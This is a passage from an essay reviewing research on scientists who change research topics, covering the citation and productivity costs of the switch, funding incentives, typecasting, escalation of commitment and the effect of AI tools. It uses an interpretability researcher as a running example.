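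Alnor also argued that specialization is an imperfect measure of experience, the amount of work someone has done on a topic. In his example, a postdoctoral researcher has written five papers, all on heart transplantation, and a professor has written 50, 25 of them on that topic. The postdoctoral researcher is more specialized, but the professor has five times as much experience with the topic, and working on other topics has not reduced it.

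Let **a** be a list of past papers by topic and **b** the topics of a new paper. Leaving aside some refinements, such as credit for related topics, Alnor's measures are

specialization = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|) and experience = (**a** · **b**) / |**b**|.

If the new paper is entirely on heart transplantation, **b** is (1, 0). The postdoctoral researcher's list is (5, 0), which gives a specialization of 1 and an experience of 5. If the professor's other papers are all on one topic, her list is (25, 25), with a length of about 35.4. Her specialization is 25 / 35.4, or about 0.71, and her experience is 25.

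Alnor applied these measures to 992,519 biomedical papers from 2000 to 2008, adding up the records of all the authors on each paper. Papers from teams one standard deviation above the average in specialization were 55% more likely to be among the 5% most cited than papers from teams one standard deviation below it. The same gap in experience corresponded to a 133% higher likelihood. Alnor then compared papers that exactly the same team had published in the same year, a sample of 9,588 papers. The odds of reaching the top 5% were 50% higher for the more specialized paper and 109% higher for the one on which the team had more experience.

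Specialization in this sense is a cosine similarity, so it is close to the opposite of pivot size. The weaker results of large pivots may therefore come largely from inexperience in the new area, and only partly from leaving the old one. This matters for a researcher who plans to stay in the new area, because she gains experience with every paper. Her old papers keep her measured specialization low for years, but they don't reduce her knowledge of the new topic.

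The team scores are also relevant to the advice that newcomers should work with established specialists. A newcomer who joins such a team publishes papers with high experience scores, and such papers tend to do well. But the score measures the whole team's experience, so it cannot show whether the newcomer contributed much. Teams may also write more often on topics where they are already succeeding, so some of their experience may result from their success.

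The value of depth may depend on what is happening in the field. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some areas of theoretical mathematics, but the authorities had kept most of their results from the rest of the world. When those results became available around 1990, researchers in some areas suddenly had much more new material to build on than researchers in others.

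The researchers followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. They classed people as specialists if all their papers before the Soviet collapse were in one of 33 subfields, and as generalists if they were in the most diverse tenth. Someone who split her papers evenly between two subfields just qualified as a generalist. After the collapse, specialists' output fell by 8% relative to that of generalists in areas with little new Soviet material. In the areas with the most new material, specialists' relative output rose by 37% compared with that baseline, which implies a net gain of about 26% over generalists in the same areas. When the researchers weighted papers by citations, the 8% fall became 22% and the 37% rise became 83%.

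Much of the gap opened because generalists did worse. Those in the fast-moving areas published 23% fewer papers than generalists elsewhere. Specialists in those areas published about 5% more than specialists elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance, and they also became more sought after as collaborators. Competition for jobs from Soviet emigrants might have produced similar results, but Teodoridis and colleagues found the same pattern in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians.

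The study measured how broad people's research was before the collapse and did not follow anyone who changed subfield afterwards, so it provides little direct evidence about switching. In its fast-moving areas, the Soviet results extended what specialists already knew. The neural networks that Bao and colleagues studied displaced older methods instead, and there the more persistent scientists had less impact. Deep knowledge of an area probably becomes more valuable when new results build on it and less valuable when they replace it.

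### How one career can show both a penalty and a gain

The paper-level and career-level results can both be right, as a hypothetical career shows. A researcher publishes eight papers on topic A over ten years, then eight on topic B over the next ten. Impact here means a paper's citations relative to the average for its field and year, so an average paper scores 1.0.

| Period | Papers | Topic | Average impact |
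|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years before the move | 8 | A | 1.0 |
| First year after the move | 2 | B | 0.5 |
| Years 2 to 4 | 2 | B | 1.0 |
| Years 5 to 10 | 4 | B | 1.5 |

The two papers from the first year are large pivots, because she had published only on A in the previous three years. Their average impact is 0.5. Her other 14 papers average (8 × 1.0 + 2 × 1.0 + 4 × 1.5) / 14, or about 1.14, so by a comparison of papers, moving away from her past work more than halved her impact.

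The comparison of first and last papers uses the same data. Her eight papers on B average (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.0 + 4 × 1.5) / 8, or about 1.13. Her direction change is 1 and her impact has risen by about 13%. In An Zeng's analysis, she would count as an infrequent switcher because she switched once in 15 opportunities, so her success would support the finding that infrequent switchers have more citations per paper.

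These figures can't be used to tell whether she was right to move, because both types of study compare her with her own past, and the career she would have had if she had stayed can't be observed. If her work on A would have reached 1.3 over the second decade, moving lowered her average impact by about 0.17. If A was running out of good problems and her work would have fallen to 0.8, moving raised it by about 0.33.

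Now suppose that she tries B and then returns to A, so her last eight papers are the two weak ones on B followed by six on A. The pivot data still contain two large pivots with low impact. But 6/8 of her last eight papers are on A and 2/8 are on B, so their similarity to her earlier work is 6 / √40, or about 0.95, and her direction change is about 0.05. A brief excursion therefore adds to the measured pivot penalty but barely counts as a change of direction.

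A career can also change direction without a single large pivot. Yu and colleagues found that the change in a researcher's direction from the start to the end of a career correlated almost perfectly with the average change between adjacent sets of papers. They inferred that large moves usually happen in small steps. A physicist who replaces a fifth of her topics every few years may end up in an entirely different area, even though each of her papers counts as a small pivot. If she succeeded, her career would be evidence both that small pivots are an advantage and that a large change of direction is.

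The two studies also measure distance differently. Hill and colleagues compared the journals that papers cite across all of science, while Yu and colleagues compared subfield codes on papers in one physics society's journals. A move between two subfields of physics can count as a complete change by subfield codes but only a moderate one by cited journals, because physicists in many subfields cite the same general journals. If a physicist moved to biology and published there, the physics data would not include those papers. The gains reported in *Become a better you* therefore come from moves within physics and may not extend to the longer moves that have the largest pivot penalty.

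Samples limited to researchers who kept publishing make changing topics look safer than it is. In Yu and colleagues' study, a physicist had to publish eight papers after moving to count as having changed direction completely. Suppose a physicist wrote 30 papers on topic A, published three weak papers on topic B and then left research. Her last eight papers would include five on A and three on B, giving a direction change of 0.14. Her failed move would therefore count as a small change of direction accompanied by a fall in impact, which would make staying look worse. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their results leave out people who tried to change and failed to publish enough. Hill and colleagues scored each paper as a pivot when it appeared, so her three weak papers would count against moving.

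Regression to the mean can also distort comparisons with a researcher's own past. Suppose two physicists have the same expected impact of 1.0, but by luck one averages 1.3 on her early papers and the other 0.7. If neither has any further luck, both will average 1.0 later, so the first will appear to have declined by 23% and the second to have improved by 43%. If disappointing early results also made the second physicist more likely to change topic, her move would be associated with a large gain that would have happened anyway.

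This mechanism requires that the people who moved furthest had the weakest starts, which is plausible but not certain. It could also work in the opposite direction and add to the pivot penalty, because a researcher who leaves a topic after an unusually successful paper will probably do less well next time, whatever she works on.

### The number of papers

There is less evidence on how much people publish than on citations, and it points to smaller effects. In An Zeng's data, the most productive tenth of physicists switched topics less than average in roughly their first 12 years and more than average after that. Frequent switching went with fewer citations per paper throughout a career.

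One possible reason for the reversal is that young researchers have to learn each new topic themselves, while established ones lead groups whose members work on several topics at once. A large group's papers would then alternate between topics, and its leader would appear to switch often because she publishes a lot. The study also counted output over the whole career, so switching in year 25 cannot have caused the papers that came before it. The figures therefore give no reason to expect older researchers to publish more by switching topics.

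Yu and colleagues measured productivity as the time between the first and the eighth paper in each set. For adjacent sets of papers, changing direction made no difference to speed. Across whole careers, physicists who had moved further had also sped up more, but this relationship disappeared among physicists with similar numbers of papers. It was a side effect of having written many papers, since prolific people have more time to drift away from their first topic and are also more likely to publish faster than they did as students.

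This result is reassuring about the pace of work after a move, but like the pivot data, it can miss the time spent learning a new topic. If the move comes between the two sets of papers, the result leaves out the gap before the first new paper.

According to Alnor's review, a 2007 study by the sociologist Erin Leahey found that more specialized sociologists published more and earned more. Leahey measured specialization by the number of distinct keywords a sociologist had used relative to their number of publications. This measure may partly reflect output itself, because people who write more papers are more likely to reuse keywords.

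Her later work separates breadth within a paper from breadth across a career. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of a 2017 article, examined about 32,000 papers by 854 scientists at American research centres with links to industry. They scored papers as more interdisciplinary if they cited several unrelated fields. Scientists at the 80th percentile of this score had published 24 papers and received 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations at the 20th percentile. Individual scientists also published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the difference in output is not merely due to less productive people choosing such work.

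The interdisciplinary papers included more hits and more failures. A paper can combine distant fields that its authors have known for years, so this need not conflict with the finding that large pivots produce fewer extreme successes. When Leahey and colleagues also counted the citations that scientists lose by publishing less, the gain in citations became a slight net loss.

Scientists who published in several fields but kept each paper within one field published more than others, although this estimate was fairly uncertain. Those who combined unrelated fields in the same paper published less. The difference was smaller for people who worked repeatedly with the same collaborators, and it was close to zero in the most interdisciplinary fields.

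*Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) located the main difficulty in the early stages, when scientists plan, coordinate and carry out the work, because the delay does not seem to come from journals. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review. Among working papers the scientists had posted online, those eventually published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than the rest.

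Interviews with people who had learned a second field support this explanation. In *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, Leahey reported on 18 established scholars who held a fellowship for formal training outside their discipline. They said that interdisciplinary work was harder and slower and reduced their output. One told her that moving between philosophy and mathematics was "a bit of a stretch of the brain". But these scholars were trying to combine two fields, and someone who gave up the first would not have to keep thinking in both.

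The closest evidence on people who left their field comes from a 2003 national survey of American university teachers, analyzed as a check in the same project. Those who worked in a different field from their doctorate reported significantly fewer publications than those who had stayed. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they had to teach. Xiang and colleagues found no such gap among doctoral students who had changed subject, perhaps because a doctorate gives newcomers several years of paid time and supervision to learn the new field, which researchers who move later seldom get.

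## The cost of retraining in time, money and support

Researchers who change topic after their doctorate have to find time to learn the new one, and publication records hardly show how much time this takes. Ramp-up time is the period after a switch when a researcher produces less than an established researcher in the new area.

Suppose the interpretability researcher moves to adversarial training. She starts at 40% of the output of an established colleague and improves steadily until she catches up after two years. Over those two years she averages 70%, so she loses 30% of two years, or 0.6 of a year's work. If a specialist also spends one day a week helping her for the first six months, that costs another 0.1 of a working year. In general,

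lost work = (1 − *q*) × *T* / 2 + *h*,

where *q* is her starting output as a share of her colleague's, *T* is the ramp-up time in years and *h* is the time other people spend helping her. Somebody also has to pay her salary and her computing bills in the meantime.

These numbers are invented, and real values of *q* and *T* are hard to observe. Economists have therefore inferred the cost of moving from how much money it takes to draw scientists to a topic, and from what scientists do when their own topic becomes less rewarding.

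### The price of a change of direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets most applicants propose their own topics. It also issues calls for work on narrow subjects, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money scientists need before they will switch topics.

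The method relies on each call being close to some scientists' earlier work and far from that of others. Myers combined the money available in each competition, usually $2 million to $3 million, with how similar the call was to each scientist's past research and whether the scientist applied. According to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), he based similarity on the terms that the call and the scientist's work had in common.

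The logic resembles a simple rule, although Myers's model has more parts. A scientist applies if

*p* × (*B* − *c*) > *a*,

where *p* is her chance of winning, *B* is what the grant is worth to her, *c* is the cost of changing direction as far as the call requires, and *a* is the trouble of writing the application. Suppose 10% of scientists apply to a $2 million call close to their work, but only 4% apply when a call for the same amount is further away. If the more distant call attracts 10% once it offers $3 million, and the odds of winning are the same, the extra distance costs these scientists the equivalent of $1 million in grant money. In practice a larger sum also attracts more rivals and lowers *p*, so Myers used a model that allows for competition between applicants.

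In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), written before the final version of his study came out, Myers estimated that a scientist would want roughly $4 million to change her research by 30%, far more than any common type of NIH grant provides. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) carried the abstract of an earlier version of the study. In that version, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Both figures are large, but they measure distance in different units, so neither confirms the other.

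*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that, in the raw data, the probability of applying rose with both money and the similarity of a scientist's work to the call, but much more steeply with similarity. Being in the top 1% for similarity had an effect roughly 100 times as large as being at the 80th percentile. So even a scientist whose work was closer to the topic than that of four fifths of her peers was very unlikely to apply, compared with the few people already working on it.

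The $4 million figure overstates the cost of retraining. It is grant money, which a scientist has to spend on staff, equipment and experiments for a project she may not much want to do, so it is worth less to her than the same amount of income. Myers's method also combines the time needed to learn with her other reasons for not switching. She may find the new topic dull, doubt that it will lead anywhere, or expect her next application to fail if she neglects her main line of work. Somebody who already wanted to leave her topic would need much less persuading.

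Myers observed that changes of 30% are common in the data. The NIH rarely offers scientists $4 million to make such a change, so most who make one must have other reasons, such as curiosity or a disappointing result, or find it unusually easy. The estimate is best understood as the price of getting scientists to change topics when they otherwise would not have.

Congress influences which subjects get targeted calls, which can also bias the estimated cost of switching, a problem Myers addressed in the study's online appendix. If Congress favours subjects that scientists were already taking up, scientists will seem more responsive to money than they are, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if it favours subjects that scientists avoid for reasons unrelated to retraining. Switching costs also depend on the setting. A biomedical laboratory has animals, instruments and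 trained technicians tied to one line of work, so a researcher who needs mainly a computer may have lower switching costs.

### What happens when the money runs out

Myers also examined how the grants affected the winners. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

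This casts doubt on the idea that the main obstacle is the one-time work of learning a new subject. If it were, scientists who had done that work with NIH money would have less reason to go back. Some of the burden probably recurs. Their equipment, students and reputation may still be tied to the old topic, and so may their best chance of another grant. But the calls mostly attracted people who were already close to the subject and perhaps had little to learn. The result is weaker evidence about scientists who move to a distant topic and give up their old work.

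Paying scientists to change direction can still be worthwhile for the funder. In the published version of the study, Myers reported that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost. A funder that wants work on a neglected problem can choose among the scientists willing to switch, some of whom will be very good, and does not have to persuade the average scientist.

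### Leaving a crowded topic

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States pushed scientists away from topics, whereas targeted grants draw scientists towards them. Being pushed away is closer to the position of a researcher whose own agenda has run into trouble. According to *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, nearly 10% of the Soviet mathematical workforce left after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a disproportionate number settled in the United States. They were stronger in some fields than in others, so some American mathematicians suddenly faced many new competitors while others faced few.

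Borjas and Doran (2012), in *Cognitive Mobility*, found that American mathematicians moved away from the areas that received many of the arriving Soviet mathematicians. Borjas and Doran concluded that diminishing returns in crowded areas outweighed any benefit of learning from the brilliant newcomers. New mathematicians also came to avoid the topics in which the Soviets were strong.

Unlike the scientists in Myers's study, these mathematicians moved without anyone offering them millions of dollars. They also had no laboratory to rebuild. The two results are compatible because researchers move when the new topic looks better than the old one, even after allowing for the effort and expense of switching, and this can happen because the old topic has become worse. The money needed to draw a contented scientist away from her work is therefore a poor guide to how readily a discontented one will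 leave.

Mathematicians who were willing to move may still have suffered for it. In a companion study, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The comparison does not separate those who stayed and faced the competition from those who left and had to learn something else, so it cannot show which group did worse.

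Borjas and Doran's finding is also consistent with that of Teodoridis and colleagues, who found that specialists in areas with much new Soviet material did better than generalists in the same areas. A group can lose ground overall while its most specialized members lose least. Teodoridis and colleagues also followed mathematicians in many countries, while Borjas and Doran studied the country that received a large share of the emigrants. New theorems published in journals can help specialists anywhere, but competition for posts mainly affects people in the same job market.

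### Newer ideas of lower value

Newcomers to a field work more slowly, and the work they finish may also be less useful. In *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, Arts and Fleming (2018) found that inventors who entered new fields produced more novel but less valuable inventions. Exposure to unfamiliar knowledge could explain the greater novelty, and a lack of expertise could explain the lower value.

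Hill and colleagues found much the same combination among researchers whose papers departed furthest from their earlier work. A plausible reason is that having an unusual idea takes less knowledge than recognizing a bad one. An outsider may put two techniques together for the first time, while an experienced inventor may know that people have avoided doing so because the result overheats.

Working with an established specialist might reduce the loss, but a specialist who teaches a newcomer gives up some of her own research, which the calculation above includes in *h*. She may reasonably ask what she will get in return.

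### Training before reputation

Doctoral applicants have little reputation to lose, so the disadvantage that Xiang and colleagues found among those who change subject helps to separate the effect of training from that of reputation. The disadvantage is modest: the average change lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points. This equals the effect of an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale, or about a third of the advantage of a degree from one of the world's 100 top-ranked universities. Applicants who had taken part in an undergraduate research programme were 8.1 percentage points more likely to be admitted than otherwise similar applicants, a difference ten times as large. Such programmes select promising students, so the figure does not measure the effect of the training alone. But it suggests that committees care much more about signs that an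 applicant can do research than about the subject of their last degree.

Applicants who changed subject also had somewhat lower grades, averaging about 3.53 against 3.61 for those who stayed, but the estimated disadvantage of 0.80 points already accounts for this. The researchers checked the estimate by measuring the change of subject in two other ways. The disadvantage was 0.87 points when they used how often applicants move between each pair of fields, and 1.09 points when they recorded only whether the fields differed.

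The apparent benefit of a recommender who publishes in the target field, if it is real, has two possible explanations. A student usually gets such a letter by taking the recommender's course or working in their laboratory, so the letter may indicate that the student has begun to retrain. The committee may also trust a name it knows. In either case, an applicant can respond by finding work with someone in the new field before applying. The distinction matters for the theory because only retraining would make the applicant better at the research.

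The lower graduation rate among students who changed subject is better evidence about training. If 10% of the students who had stayed in their subject and were still enrolled finished in a given term, about 8.9% of those who had made an average change would. Gaps in their training are a plausible reason for the delay, since a student who has to take basic courses in the second year will start her thesis later. An unfamiliar name is an unlikely reason, because their supervisors and examiners knew them personally by then.

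However, the measure combines students who finish late with students who never finish, and some of the latter may have left because they lost interest. Xiang and colleagues acknowledged that a taste for novelty, or a weak attachment to any discipline, could lead someone both to change subject and to drop out. Selection could also hide part of the cost. If committees admit only the most promising applicants who change subject, a typical applicant would have had more trouble than those who enrol.

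The finding of no difference in publications and citations is weaker evidence than the graduation result. The researchers matched students to a publication database by name. They counted the 28.4% with no match as having published nothing and dropped another 7.0% whose names matched several people. Errors from this kind of matching tend to make real differences harder to detect. Many of the students had also enrolled only a few years earlier, so those who started slowly had not had time to build exceptional careers.

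The researchers compared the doctoral programme with the applicant's most recent degree, so someone who first took a master's degree in the new field does not count as having changed subject. Their figures therefore describe people who moved without first completing a degree in the new field. They do not show how well people do after retraining, which an established researcher with a year to spare would want to know.

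The admissions data also don't show how much of the cost of switching later in a career comes from retraining and how much from lost reputation. A researcher with 15 years of experience has more reputation to lose than a student, but she also knows how to learn a new subject and can recognize a badly designed experiment in a field she hardly knows.

### Who pays for the learning

Hardly anyone pays researchers to retrain. Funders pay for research and expect papers in return. In 2019, Myers wrote that he knew of no grant from any funder whose sole purpose was to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. He thought high adjustment costs might be keeping many scientists in work that was easy to fund but less useful to society, though he had no estimate of how many.

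In Musser's *Risky Business* (2026), the biologist Carl Bergstrom blames scientists' caution on the way people judge research. Funders assess projects before they begin, so they prefer those likely to succeed. Universities assess people by what they have produced, and even a forgiving colleague would rather see a paper than hear about a risk that failed. Both practices penalize researchers for taking time to learn a new field, because a year spent learning looks the same on their record as a year spent doing nothing. Bergstrom would like agencies to fund people instead of projects and evaluate the results afterwards.

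Secure employment seems to help researchers change topics. Musser describes a study by Dashun Wang and colleagues of 13,000 science and engineering faculty members in the US. It found that researchers published at a rising rate in the years before they received tenure, which makes their jobs permanent. Afterwards, those in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry kept up the pace or increased it. Those in more solitary subjects such as mathematics and economics published less, which Wang attributed to their branching out and taking more risks.

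One possible explanation is that a permanent salary is enough to support a mathematician who is learning a new topic, while a biologist still needs grants to pay her staff. But researchers also become older and better known as they gain tenure, so job security may not be the only cause of the change. Insecurity can also encourage risk-taking among people with little to lose. Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to avoid risks, until one told him that the chances of getting an academic job were now so poor that the student was willing to take them.

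### Whether AI assistants make entry cheaper

A language model can now explain some of what newcomers have to learn, such as a field's vocabulary or how an unfamiliar code library works. This could raise a newcomer's starting output, shorten the ramp-up time, or spare a specialist some time answering questions. The model can do little about a newcomer's lack of reputation, and it may help less with unwritten judgement than with facts.

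Research on AI and scientific output gives only indirect evidence about the cost of retraining. Musser's article describes a study by James Evans and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, that analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many articles as those who did not, and their careers advanced faster. But the AI tools favoured established fields over new ones. People who take up AI may already be more productive or better funded, so the difference in output does not measure how much AI would help a given researcher. Using machine learning to analyse images is also quite different from asking an AI assistant to explain a new literature.

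The preference for established fields is compatible with the finding by Zheng and colleagues that more scientists published in fields new to them after 2022. If ten specialists leave ten obscure topics for the same popular one, each has entered a new field, but science as a whole has become narrower. A popular topic has plenty of data and a large literature, which makes it easier for an assistant to explain and for a newcomer to enter. It also has the most competitors, and crowding can harm researchers, as it did the American mathematicians who faced an influx of rivals.

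Higher output has become harder to interpret. In *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025) asked whether papers from before and after the spread of generative AI tools are still comparable, since the tools may change researchers' wording, their references and the number of papers they produce. They cited work by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) on scientific productivity as part of this question. The problem affects most of the measures used in studies of topic switching. For example, a newcomer with an AI assistant can compile a reference list like an insider's in an afternoon, so the list is weaker evidence of what she knows than it used to be.

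Lepori and colleagues also reviewed how well language models perform tasks in the study of science. The models were more reliable at working out what a text means, as in labelling or classifying papers, than at judgements that depend on context, such as assessing the quality of research. In one experiment, GPT-4's ratings of the quality and reliability of abstracts had almost no relation to the papers' later impact. Newer models may do much better, and impact is an imperfect measure of quality. But if the pattern holds, assistants would help newcomers most with reading a field and least with deciding which of its results to trust.

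Neither the comparison of AI users with non-users nor the rise in new fields shows whether an assistant shortens ramp-up time. A direct test would randomly give an assistant to half of a group of researchers about to enter an unfamiliar field, then have specialists judge everyone's work without knowing who had received help. It would also need to check what the researchers could do later without the assistant. Someone who finishes a first project sooner because a model wrote the code may have skipped the mistakes that taught established researchers to recognize a bad result.

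## How a researcher's identity and reputation come to rest on one agenda

A researcher who has learned a new subject may find that colleagues still know her for the old one, and she may still identify with it herself. The interpretability researcher has given talks on autoencoders, taught students to use them and told her friends that she works on interpretability. When a linear probe beats an autoencoder, the result affects her standing and her sense of what she is good at, as well as her opinion of the method. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have studied several ways people become tied to a line of work. Most of their evidence comes from outside alignment, and some of it from outside science.

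### Typecasting

Typecasting is employers' habit of considering people only for the kind of work they have already done. Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues (2002), in *Robust Identities or Non-Entities?*, a study of Hollywood actors, treated it as a rational response to ignorance. Employers with too many applicants first narrow the field to those who clearly belong in a category, and only then compare them. If ability is hard to see and past work is the only guide to it, employers can't easily tell someone who has done a little of everything from someone who has failed at everything. Experience should make employers less suspicious of such generalists, because incompetent people tend not to last.

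To test the idea, Zuckerman and colleagues checked which of 32,141 actors who appeared in films between 1992 and 1994 worked again in the next three years. They scored each actor's concentration in a genre from 0 to 1, based on how unlikely it would be if studios had assigned roles at random. Newcomers with the average score of 0.41 had a 16.4% chance of working again, compared with 21.3% for those with a score of 0.90. Among actors who had made films before 1992, the chance was 38.4% at the average score and 33.5% at 0.90.

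Among these actors, specialists' advantage in getting work shrank as they gained practice. If skill alone explained the advantage, it should have lasted or grown. Casting directors also admitted in interviews that typecasting kept capable people out of roles, and five of the 13 in the second round thought actors were right to complain. However, the study recorded the films that actors made, not the roles that studios offered them, so it cannot distinguish veterans who turned down work from those who were offered none. A concentrated record also clearly reduced an actor's chances in other genres in only two of the eight genres tested, action and comedy.

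Trapido (2015), in *How novelty in knowledge earns recognition*, found something similar among academic electrical engineers, even though scientists' ability should be easier to judge than actors' because anyone can read their earlier work. Acclaimed authors received extra recognition for new work, but disproportionately when it was consistent with what they were already known for. However, when engineers had won acclaim for highly novel work, their next highly novel work also received extra recognition, as did their students' highly novel work. A researcher known for surprising ideas may therefore lose less by changing topic than one known for autoencoders, although Trapido studied how readers receive novelty and not what happens to people who switch.

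Typecasting gives a researcher more to lose by publicly acknowledging a negative result, even if it doesn't change what she privately believes. If autoencoders are the only reason anyone would interview her, she has a motive to describe the result as a problem with one version of the method. A senior researcher risks less by being frank, but people will still ask her to review autoencoder papers and send her students who want to work on autoencoders.

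Staying with the same employer may not help much. *Typecasting and Generalism in Firm and Market* (Zuckerman, 2005) compared the old studio system, in which film companies employed actors and assigned them to roles, with the later market of independent actors. Typecasting restricted actors about as much under both. Managers have films to finish, and the safest choice for a western is an actor who has just made one, even if knowing their staff well might otherwise lead managers to experiment more.

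### When a method becomes part of a group's identity

A researcher can also come to define herself by a method without any pressure from employers. For *Essential Tensions* (2005), the sociologist Edward Hackett interviewed and observed academic research groups in the life sciences. He described how a group's identity forms around its questions and the materials, instruments and techniques it has mastered. This identity builds up gradually as people learn the same techniques, publish together and train newcomers to do what they do.

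Such an identity is useful because applicants know what they would learn in the group, and its leader has a reason to turn down projects that would scatter everyone's effort. But it may affect which question people ask first after a negative result. A group that thinks of itself as the autoencoder group is likely to ask what went wrong with the autoencoder, while one that thinks of itself as trying to detect deception in AI systems can more easily ask whether to switch to probes. A good group would ask both questions, but it may spend a year on the first before it reaches the second.

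Hackett could see the work and hear people explain it. This kind of evidence is good for studying how identities form, but it cannot show how much an identity delays a change of method, because a group that keeps its old method may be protecting its identity or just using what it does best. Separating the two would require comparing groups that had similar skills and equipment but differed in how attached they were to them. Such groups are hard to find, since skill and attachment grow together.

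### Escalation of commitment

People responsible for a failing choice sometimes invest more in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that a predecessor had made this choice. All of them then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table gives the average amount they gave to the originally chosen division.

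| Who made the first choice | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| A predecessor | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Students who had chosen a division gave it more money than students who inherited the choice. The difference was $0.83 million when the division had done well and $3.64 million when it had done badly. Students who made the choice may have had a higher opinion of the division, but that would have led them to give it more after success as well as after failure. Because the difference was much larger after failure, most of the extra money was a response to failure. Staw's explanation was self-justification. If the division recovered, the students' first decision would turn out to have been right.

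The effect has not appeared reliably. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) made seven comparisons with 365 participants, including direct repetitions of Staw's design, and found little sign of it. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a review that pooled many studies, did find that people tend to invest more when they were responsible for the first decision. The tendency is probably real but depends a good deal on the situation. The students in Staw's experiment were also spending imaginary money, and they had no expertise in the divisions they were funding and no career that depended on the outcome.

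In research, the person most prone to self-justification would be the one who started the agenda, raised money for it and hired people to work on it. A student who joined last year has less to justify. When an autoencoder fails, the leader may conclude that it needs more data or a larger model. She may be right. A further experiment can also be worth running for the information alone, unlike the second payment in Staw's exercise. Staw's design suggests that if she would recommend the same spending on an agenda somebody else had started, it is probably not self-justification.

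### Leaders and outsiders

The best causal evidence on how a field's leaders affect other researchers' choices comes from the deaths of eminent scientists. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their narrow subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8% more. Many of the additional papers came from newcomers to the subfield. These papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

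Since early deaths have little to do with how promising a subfield is, the star's absence probably caused the change. It is less clear how the star had kept outsiders away. Few stars held posts that would have let them block papers or grants directly, such as journal editorships or seats on funding panels. The economists concluded that outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a living leader, though close-knit groups of the star's former collaborators could also make entry harder.

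If something similar happens when a method is failing, the people most likely to say so may never start the experiment. The insiders would then see few negative results and could conclude that the method is sound. But the study covers active subfields in the life sciences, not discredited methods, and an 8% increase also means that outsiders were already doing most of their work while the star was alive.

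Anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor at an Italian university must first get approval from a national panel of senior academics in the discipline. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) examined 55,497 applications to 174 of these panels in 2012. Candidates whose work spanned several disciplines were generally less likely to win approval.

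The penalty was largest for the candidates with the strongest records. This counts against the theory of typecasting, which suggests that panels merely doubted these candidates' ability, because a strong record should have reduced that doubt. The penalty was also larger in small, distinctive disciplines and on panels whose members were highly typical of their discipline. Fini and colleagues inferred that panels were defending the boundaries of their subject, since a talented outsider could change it more than a mediocre one could. Another explanation is that panels may give little credit for work in other fields. If economists discount a candidate's excellent papers in biology, candidates with the most achievements elsewhere would lose the most. In either case, success in one field may be worth less than a researcher expects when she applies to another. But these candidates combined disciplines,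 and many may never have switched from one to another.

### Language researchers after ChatGPT

We might expect all four processes in natural language processing, the field that develops ways for computers to handle human language. For years its researchers had built separate systems to translate, summarize or judge the mood of a text. Then large language models began to do many of these tasks on request. Many researchers quickly saw their subject lose its purpose, although, unlike with a negative result, nobody had shown that the older methods were wrong.

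Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former members of the field for an oral history. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and he called his reaction a "career-existential crisis". According to Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, a rival's success normally ends a single project, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, whole types of research became uninteresting or impractical for academics. A week later, someone at a leading conference asked whether it would be the field's last conference.

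The loss was heavier for people without a secure position. Callison-Burch said it helped to have tenure, and that some doctoral students had formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student, recalled that students who had already begun their dissertations had to change direction sharply. Nobody he knew left, but some became cynical or stopped trying very hard. At the AI company Hugging Face, Nazneen Rajani had been free to choose her own research. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, her manager told her that the company had dismissed some of the research team and that she could stay if she picked one of two kinds of work on building language models. She felt this went against the company's culture.

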